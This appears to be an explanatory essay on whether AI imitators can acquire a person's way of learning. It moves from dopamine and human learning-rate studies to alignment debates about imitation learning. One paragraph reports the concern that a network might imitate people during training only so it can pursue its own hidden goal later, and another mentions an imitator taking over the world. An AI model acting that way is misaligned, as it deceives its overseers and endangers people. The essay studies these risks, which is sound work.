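In *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025) had 41 people rate the cues and outcomes in a learning task. They then calculated errors in predicting risk twice, once using each person's own ratings and once using the objective odds. Activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that responds to risk, followed the errors based on ratings more closely than those based on the odds.

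Reports could also reveal misunderstandings about, for example, how the spaceships work. But to locate zero from a rating, we have to assume that the person gives a middle rating to something they neither like nor dislike. Asking for a prediction may also make people think harder about the next outcome, and so change how they learn from it. And a habit may guide someone's choices without their knowing it, so they might sincerely give the wrong reason for them.

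### Recording dopamine

Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, is the best-known candidate for observing learning directly. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes a 1997 report by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired more after unexpected juice, but not after expected juice, and fired less when expected juice did not arrive. The term r − Q in the delta rule follows the same pattern.

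Two learners can make similar choices while making different prediction errors, so measuring dopamine might distinguish them. Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, using five mice that chose between two ports for water. One port gave water 75 percent of the time and the other never did, and the ports switched roles without warning after the mouse had received between 7 and 23 rewards.

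The mice's choices ruled out a simple reinforcement learner. But the choices couldn't distinguish Bayesian learners, which estimate the probability that the ports have swapped, from more complex reinforcement learners with features such as forgetting or a changing learning rate. The researchers then compared each model's prediction errors with the dopamine released after each outcome. The two Bayesian models improved the log-likelihood by 81 and 119 relative to the simple learner, while none of the complex reinforcement learners improved it by more than 23.

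One reason was that after several rewards in a row, the reinforcement learners' prediction errors shrank toward zero, but the dopamine response to each reward leveled off above zero. A Bayesian learner still assigns some probability to the ports having just swapped, so another reward remains slightly unexpected. An earlier study of mice, *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, also found that a learner that estimates the hidden parts of its situation explained dopamine better than a standard reinforcement learner. However, Qü and colleagues still couldn't tell their two Bayesian models apart.

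This evidence depends on a model of what dopamine does. One of the two Bayesian models doesn't use prediction errors to learn, so Qü and colleagues had to calculate them for it from the difference between expected and actual reward. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* instead fits a learner that treats dopamine itself as the reward, using recordings from another part of the brain in mice that moved around freely without any explicit reward. If dopamine signals a prediction error, though, it doesn't directly measure what an animal wants, because a prediction error also depends on what the animal expected.

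A brain signal that tracks prediction errors may not cause the learning we observe. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) reports such a signal in mice doing a two-step task. Rewards strongly affected the mice's later choices, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons when the outcome arrived did not. The dopamine signal may therefore have reflected an inference that another part of the brain had already computed.

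Evidence from people is less direct. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task behind the spaceship game. The researchers expected brain scans to show a purely model-free prediction error in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine. The signal instead mixed model-free and model-based predictions in the same proportions as the choices did, so they would have misread it if they had assumed it was model-free. According to *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, nobody had yet shown which kind of reward prediction error dopamine represents in people.

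### A person can't start again

Varying an experiment to make it more informative can also change the person. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* (Simoens, Braem and colleagues, 2026), 50 people dropped a cage to catch crabs at several places around an island. The cage's movements gave a direct measure of learning. If someone dropped the cage at position 50, saw the crabs at 80 and moved the cage to 65, they had corrected half of the error, so their learning rate was 0.5.

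People's learning rates fell during each visit as they found out where the crabs were. But people also learned to start each visit with a higher rate in places where the first crabs were a reliable guide than in places where they weren't. A second experiment with 53 people had the same result. So people were learning how fast to learn while the researchers were measuring their learning rates. Researchers can add a rule for how the learning rate changes, but then they have to identify that rule too.

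We also can't return someone to an earlier state. Once a player has seen four wins followed by four failures, we can't test how they would have responded to the alternating sequence without that experience. Using new machines helps, but the player may carry over expectations about machines in general. Valentin and colleagues point out that someone who has found a machine that always pays may look for another one in the next block. We could randomly assign different people to the two sequences, but we would learn only the average effect, not how any one person would have responded to the other sequence.

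These limits matter most for learning that takes years. We could measure how an hour of praise affects a pianist's choices, but we can't find out what the same pianist would want after a childhood without praise. To predict that from a short experiment, we would have to assume that the same rule describes both an hour and decades of learning.

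## Can an imitator acquire a person's way of learning?

Nobody has yet shown that an imitator can acquire a person's way of learning. Networks trained on records of simple learning programs can learn new tasks by trial and error, but it is often unclear whether they copied the program's learning rule or found an easier method that works on the same tasks. Whether imitators can acquire human learning matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because some proposals rely on copies of people that would have to keep learning as they work.

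### Why imitate people?

Imitation appeals to some safety researchers because people have not destroyed humanity. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over everyone else, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and then let humanity die out would be a poor imitation of a human. Training rewards an imitator for being hard to tell apart from a person, so they think anyone who predicts this outcome needs a very careful argument.

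Some of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer are about identification, because each involves a different process that could fit the same data. Krueger suggested in 2019 that "do this in the best possible way" is often a simpler description of what someone did than "do this as a human would". An imitator that learned the simpler description might take extreme measures that no human would. Cohen and Hutter reply that a description has to fit the whole record of the person's behavior, and that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to be sure of success.

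In the same year, Hubinger and colleagues raised the subtler possibility that a network might contain a process with its own goal, which imitates people during training only so that it can pursue that goal later. Cohen and Hutter argue that the network would have to calculate what a human would do with or without this process, so the process would add nothing to its accuracy, and training would tend to gradually remove it. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

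Their case seems strong for situations like those in the data. It is weaker for an imitator that has gone through experiences no human has had, because then we don't know what a good imitation would do.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. It recommends asking a model to predict what people would do in hypothetical circumstances instead, although even this is still limited to what some conceivable human could do.

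Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of agents, developed a proposal with Abram Demski to get past this limit by alternating between augmentation and distillation. During augmentation, a trusted person works with an AI advisor slightly smarter than they are. The person doesn't trust the advisor, and follows a protocol meant to ensure that its advice won't harm them on average. During distillation, developers record what the pair does and train an imitator on the record. The imitator then takes the person's place and works with a smarter advisor, and the cycle repeats.

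One of Wyeth's examples shows how someone could use advice from an advisor they don't trust. Suppose you can take $6 or gamble on a number drawn at random from ten. The gamble pays $10 if the number has some property that you can verify but can't work out yourself. If the advisor shows that seven of the numbers win, the gamble is worth at least $7, which is more than the $6. If the advisor shows only five, the gamble might be worth as little as $5, because the other five may all be losing numbers that the advisor kept quiet about, so a cautious person would take the $6.

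Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25 percent even if everyone did everything right, and later doubted that the plan is workable as it stands. An AI advisor can do a huge amount of calculation during training, which makes it hard to limit what the advisor can work out. Even a perfect protocol would leave the problem of distillation. A person who does research with an advisor learns from it, and the imitator would have to do the same.

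### An hour, a few months or a thousand years

How closely an imitator has to match a person's learning depends on how long it will act for them.

Over an hour, people mostly use what they already know, so an imitator can do well if it matches the person's current policy and their short-term reactions to what happens. Steven Byrnes, a critic of Wyeth's proposal, thinks imitators can do this very well. Success isn't guaranteed, though, since a model such as Centaur can predict people's next choices well but behave less like them when it acts alone.

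Over a few months, a researcher may learn a new field, give up on a promising idea and get better at noticing mistakes. Byrnes gives the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes thinks language models can imitate Joe before and after that month, but can't imitate the learning process itself, at least not well enough to imitate someone building a field that isn't in the training data.

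The most ambitious demand on an imitator is to predict what someone would conclude after thinking for longer than anyone lives. Wyeth considered running a copy of a researcher at ten times normal speed, and called this very promising if the copy stayed faithful for a long time. But Wyeth thinks it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, and notes that it isn't clear what the right answer would be, since nobody has lived that long.

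### AlphaZero and the search for a learner

Byrnes argued that replacing a person with an imitator would be a huge step backward, because the imitator, unlike the person, can't keep figuring out new things. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should also learn.

Byrnes tested this reasoning on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose its developers stop its training when it reaches an Elo rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. They then train a general-purpose network on the full record of AlphaZero's progress from 0 to 2500, freeze the network, and try to use it to continue the improvement to 3500 without any self-play or further training. A player rated 2500 would expect to score about 0.3 points in 100 games against one rated 3500. Copying a finished AlphaZero is easy, but Byrnes felt sure that the network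 could not reproduce the process by which AlphaZero improves.

The writer gwern replied that a language model could carry out AlphaZero's method in text. In Go, for example, it could write down a board position with an estimate of how good each point is, explore the most promising moves, and use what it finds to correct the estimates. A context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, already had room for about 200 such positions. But in gwern's version the model also updates its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so that it learns to predict the improved estimates. A language model might therefore learn as AlphaZero does, but this isn't the test Byrnes proposed, which ruled out changes to the weights. Byrnes didn't particularly disagree with gwern's reply.

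Wyeth at first agreed that the network would fail, then said a future imitator could succeed if it had the same game simulator as AlphaZero and played about as many games. This test also differs from Byrnes's, because it lets the imitator practice. It is arguably a fairer test for imitating people, who also need new experience to learn.

Wyeth and Byrnes came closer to agreement when they discussed imitation as a search. Wyeth imagined a system that runs an actual learning algorithm, which changes as it gains experience. Training adjusts how this algorithm learns until the system behaves as the person does. Byrnes restated the idea as starting with a family of learning algorithms known to include the person's, then using the person's behavior to find the right one. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle if someone supplied the family.

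Researchers who fit α and β to a player's choices already do this on a very small scale, and they have trouble even with two numbers. A family of algorithms that included human learning would be vastly larger. According to Byrnes, even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms have covered only about 100 bits, or 10³⁰ possibilities, which is tiny compared with the information in a learning algorithm's source code. A choice between two slot machines provides at most one bit, and usually much less. Someone's writing and conversation provide far more, but much of that information is about what the person knows, not how they learn.

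Byrnes also asked why anyone with such a copy would need the rest of Wyeth's plan, since they could run a million copies at 100 times normal speed and have them work on alignment. Wyeth answered that running many copies for shorter periods would be powerful but costly compared with other ways of using AI, and that people would eventually want abilities beyond a human's.

A simpler option is to train an imitator and then add some other method of continual learning. Byrnes objects that the argument that imitation is safe would no longer apply. If an imitator learns Pac-Man from people who are nice to the ghosts, and then keeps learning by trying to raise its score, it will soon stop being nice to them.

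Developers often try to prevent this by penalizing a system for straying too far from the imitator's behavior. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this safeguard isn't reliable when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) raises the related concern that many methods for testing and aligning AI systems assume the model doesn't change.

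Wyeth's search would avoid adding a second objective, because the imitator would learn new things only the way the person does. But the case for its safety would depend on whether developers had identified the person's learning rule and drives well enough.

### Can a frozen network keep learning?

Byrnes developed the objection into a more general argument in 2026. Suppose a network watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million steps, and developers then freeze the network's weights. The program it watched improved by changing its own weights. To continue that improvement, the frozen network would have to work out what millions of further changes would do, using only its temporary internal activity.

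Byrnes acknowledges that an ideal imitator that considered every possible program would acquire a person's way of learning, but nobody could build one. A real network can only find methods that its architecture can carry out with frozen weights. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the results of millions of learning steps is to run them, and that anyone who does so is no longer doing imitation learning. Wyeth disputes the second conclusion, because imitation could still be how we find out which learning algorithm to run. This disagreement seems to be mostly about what to call such a system.

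The more substantial disagreement is about whether written notes could replace changes to the weights. Byrnes imagines a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra. The model is given several textbooks on the subject and asked to solve problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because the concepts build on each other and the model goes through only a limited number of processing steps before it produces each word. A human student would be slow too, but after several weeks the student would have changed and would understand sentences that had been gibberish.

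One critic replied that a model can write down what it has worked out and read it back, which removes the limit on the total number of steps. Byrnes answered that if the model can't understand eigenvectors from the textbook, it won't understand its own notes about them either. The critic suggested that further training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself and to notice when it hasn't understood something. Such a model might also be very useful without learning anything as new as linear algebra.

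Another commenter thought the argument was about one type of network. A network that processes each word in a fixed number of layers can carry out only about that many learning updates in one pass, a limit that a recurrent network doesn't have. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network's internal state, if large enough, could in principle hold another learner's weights, but he doesn't think training would produce this in practice.

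Notes are useful for less demanding kinds of learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes models getting better at using memory files and long contexts, and predicts that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Some models handled their notes badly. Kimi K2.5, for example, kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. But a system that learns well doesn't necessarily learn as a particular person does, just as two excellent students can take very different things from the same year of study.

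### What did the imitators copy?

Laskin and colleagues provided the first well-known evidence by training networks on learning histories, a method they called algorithm distillation. In one task, Dark Room, a player explores a 9 × 9 grid with a goal hidden on one square. The player starts each 20-step episode in the center and is rewarded for reaching the goal, which stays in the same place across episodes. They trained a network on 2,000 records of a program learning to find such goals. They then froze the network's weights and gave it new goals, and it improved over successive episodes until it did nearly as well as possible.

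*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation. The network may wander around until it gets a reward, then go back to the same place in every later episode. New rooms differ from the training rooms only in which of the 81 squares contains the goal. That is about 6 bits of information, and a single success reveals it. The network could therefore do very well without copying the learning rule of the program it watched. The essay suggests that a better test would be whether a network trained only on Dark Room could learn a different kind of task, such as collecting keys and opening boxes.

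The slot-machine experiment is stronger evidence that a network can acquire a way of learning by imitation. The better payouts were usually on odd-numbered machines during training and on even-numbered ones during testing. The network still did nearly as well as the program it had learned from, so it wasn't just repeating a preference for odd numbers. But that program's rule needs little more than a count of plays and an average payout for each machine, so copying it is weak evidence that a network could copy how a person learns mathematics.

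The networks also needed less experience to learn than the original programs did, which Laskin and colleagues present as an advantage. In Dark Room, the original program learned from 100 copies of the player exploring at once, but each record showed only one copy. The player in each record therefore improved much faster than its own experience could explain, and the network learned to improve that fast. The network also learned faster when the researchers kept only every tenth episode of a single player's record.

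Records of a person leave out much of what the person learns from, such as conversations and private reading. An imitator trained on these records might learn to change its mind after much less evidence than the person would need, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted a faithful copy.

Later work gives a mixed picture:

- *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) reports that earlier methods tend to copy the original program's inefficient behavior. This suggests that they do pick up something of how the program learns. The paper treats this as a flaw and adds planning to overcome it.
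- *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) adds an objective based on reward. Like planning, this is meant to make the network perform better, not to make it a closer copy.
- *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* describes evidence that networks can memorize, work out which kind of situation they are in, or genuinely learn, depending on their training data. All three can look like learning on familiar tasks.
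- *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes the network as first inferring which task it faces, then acting as the original program would on that task. It also points out that most versions have a fixed context window and discard older experience. That is a serious limitation for imitating months of learning.

Byrnes is unimpressed by this research because it rarely separates learning what the teacher knows from learning how the teacher learns. Someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game might then win in two, but only because they saw the winning strategy. Byrnes proposes ending the training records well before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether the student discovers better strategies than the teacher had found by that point. A commenter offered a supposed example, but the student had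 probably seen the teacher's later successes. Byrnes also notes one comparison in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* where no student did better than the teaching records in its context window.

In a small experiment by another commenter, a network came closer to passing. The commenter trained a recurrent network to imitate an algorithm for learning to play slot machines over 50 plays, and the network kept learning until the 100th. This suggests that networks with frozen weights can extend a simple learning rule beyond the length of their training records. The experiment doesn't show whether they could do the same for a rule as complicated as a person's.

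### How a small error grows

Even if an imitator acquires nearly the right learning rule, the remaining error may grow. Suppose someone takes up the piano and chooses each evening between practicing and watching television. Television is worth 0. They expect practice to be worth 1, but the first six sessions are frustrating and worth −1 each, while every later session is worth 1. The person follows the delta rule with α = 0.10 and always chooses the option they expect to be worth more. An imitator has learned everything about this person correctly, except that its α is 0.12.

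| | Person (α = 0.10) | Imitator (α = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of practice at the start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After three evenings | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| After six evenings | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| Choice on the seventh evening | Practice | Television |
| Value of practice after 30 evenings | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| Practice sessions in the first year | 365 | 6 |

The person and the imitator both practice on each of the first six evenings, so nobody could detect the error from their choices. The imitator then gives up one session too early and never finds out that playing becomes enjoyable. A difference of 0.02 in learning rate is much smaller than the usual uncertainty in an estimate for one person.

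An error tends to fade when both learners go on to have the same experiences. If both had to practice every evening, for example, their values after 30 evenings would be 0.93 and 0.95, and the gap would keep shrinking. But an error can grow when it changes which experiences they have, so an imitator that works alone for months, choosing what to read and whom to listen to, has many chances to diverge from the person it imitates.

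A similar problem affects imitators that don't learn at all. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake once in every 10,000 actions in situations the person would have reached. After its first mistake, it faces unfamiliar situations and gets everything wrong. On average, it would make about half a mistake in 100 actions but about 48 in 1,000. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that errors can grow this way, with the square of the number of actions. They also found a training method that makes errors grow only in proportion to the number of actions, provided the imitator can usually recover from a mistake.

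### Asking the person

An imitator can control these errors by asking for help when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyzes an imitator that does this. The person's actions can depend on their entire history, so the person can keep learning. The imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the person and updates how plausible each one is whenever it sees the person act. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

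Suppose one plausible model gives tea probability 0.7 and coffee 0.3, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator chooses tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.1. In the piano example, the models with α = 0.10 and α = 0.12 agree completely for six evenings, so the imitator practices without asking. On the seventh evening they disagree completely, so the imitator is certain to ask, and the answer rules out the wrong model.

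Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks the person less and less often over time, and that its behavior very probably converges to the person's. They also prove that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. Prediction and imitation only require matching the person on the histories that actually arise, so the imitator never has to distinguish between models that agree on those histories, or separate the person's wants from their biases.

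In one example, the imitator learns from an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with 531,441 possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The formal guarantee is much weaker. It limits the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking for help. If all the models start out equally plausible, the limit in this example is about 10^50, while even an imitator that asked at every step would reach only 32,768.

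The method also depends on two assumptions that are difficult to meet with a real person. The first is that the true model of the person is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. The second, which their strongest results require, is that the person would respond in the same way whether they or the imitator had taken the earlier actions. But people learn by doing. If an imitator has spent three months on a research project, the person it asks for help hasn't had that practice. They could read a summary, but their answer might differ from the one they would have given after doing the work themselves.

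### How much identification is enough?

To imitate an hour of a person's work, we may not need to identify their learning rule, because several rules could produce similar enough choices over such a short period. Information about other people can fill in much of what we don't know about this person, and the developers can check the imitator by giving it and the person the same tasks.

For a few months of work, the imitator needs a rule that matches the person's on the histories it is likely to meet, including those its own mistakes create. A record of the person's ordinary life may not contain those histories. Developers could reduce the risk of a mismatch by keeping the person involved and regularly comparing the imitator's behavior with theirs, and by testing situations where plausible models disagree, as on the seventh evening at the piano. These checks would make the imitator more reliable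 but use up much of the time it was supposed to save.

The accuracy an imitator needs also depends on its purpose. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument doesn't require a copy of any particular person, because almost anyone would refuse to let humanity die out. An imitator with somewhat unusual learning rates might be a poor copy of Joe and still be a safe, recognizably human researcher. Wyeth's proposal requires more accuracy, because each imitator is supposed to preserve the values of the person it replaces. The proposal also repeats the process, so an error in one imitator could carry over to the next.

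Even a complete record of someone's life might not show how their views would change over a thousand years of reflection. Suppose that over 50 years of thinking, a person gradually gives more weight to the interests of strangers. In one model, this weight rises every year by 0.1 percent of its original level. In another, it starts rising at the same rate but gradually levels off, never exceeding twice its original level.

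| Time spent thinking | Increase if it continues steadily | Increase if it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 years | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 years | 1,000% | 100% |

No realistic measurement could distinguish 5.0 from 4.9 percent in one person, and nobody could wait long enough to see which model was right. We could ask the person which conclusion they expect to reach, but they would have to answer before doing the thinking.
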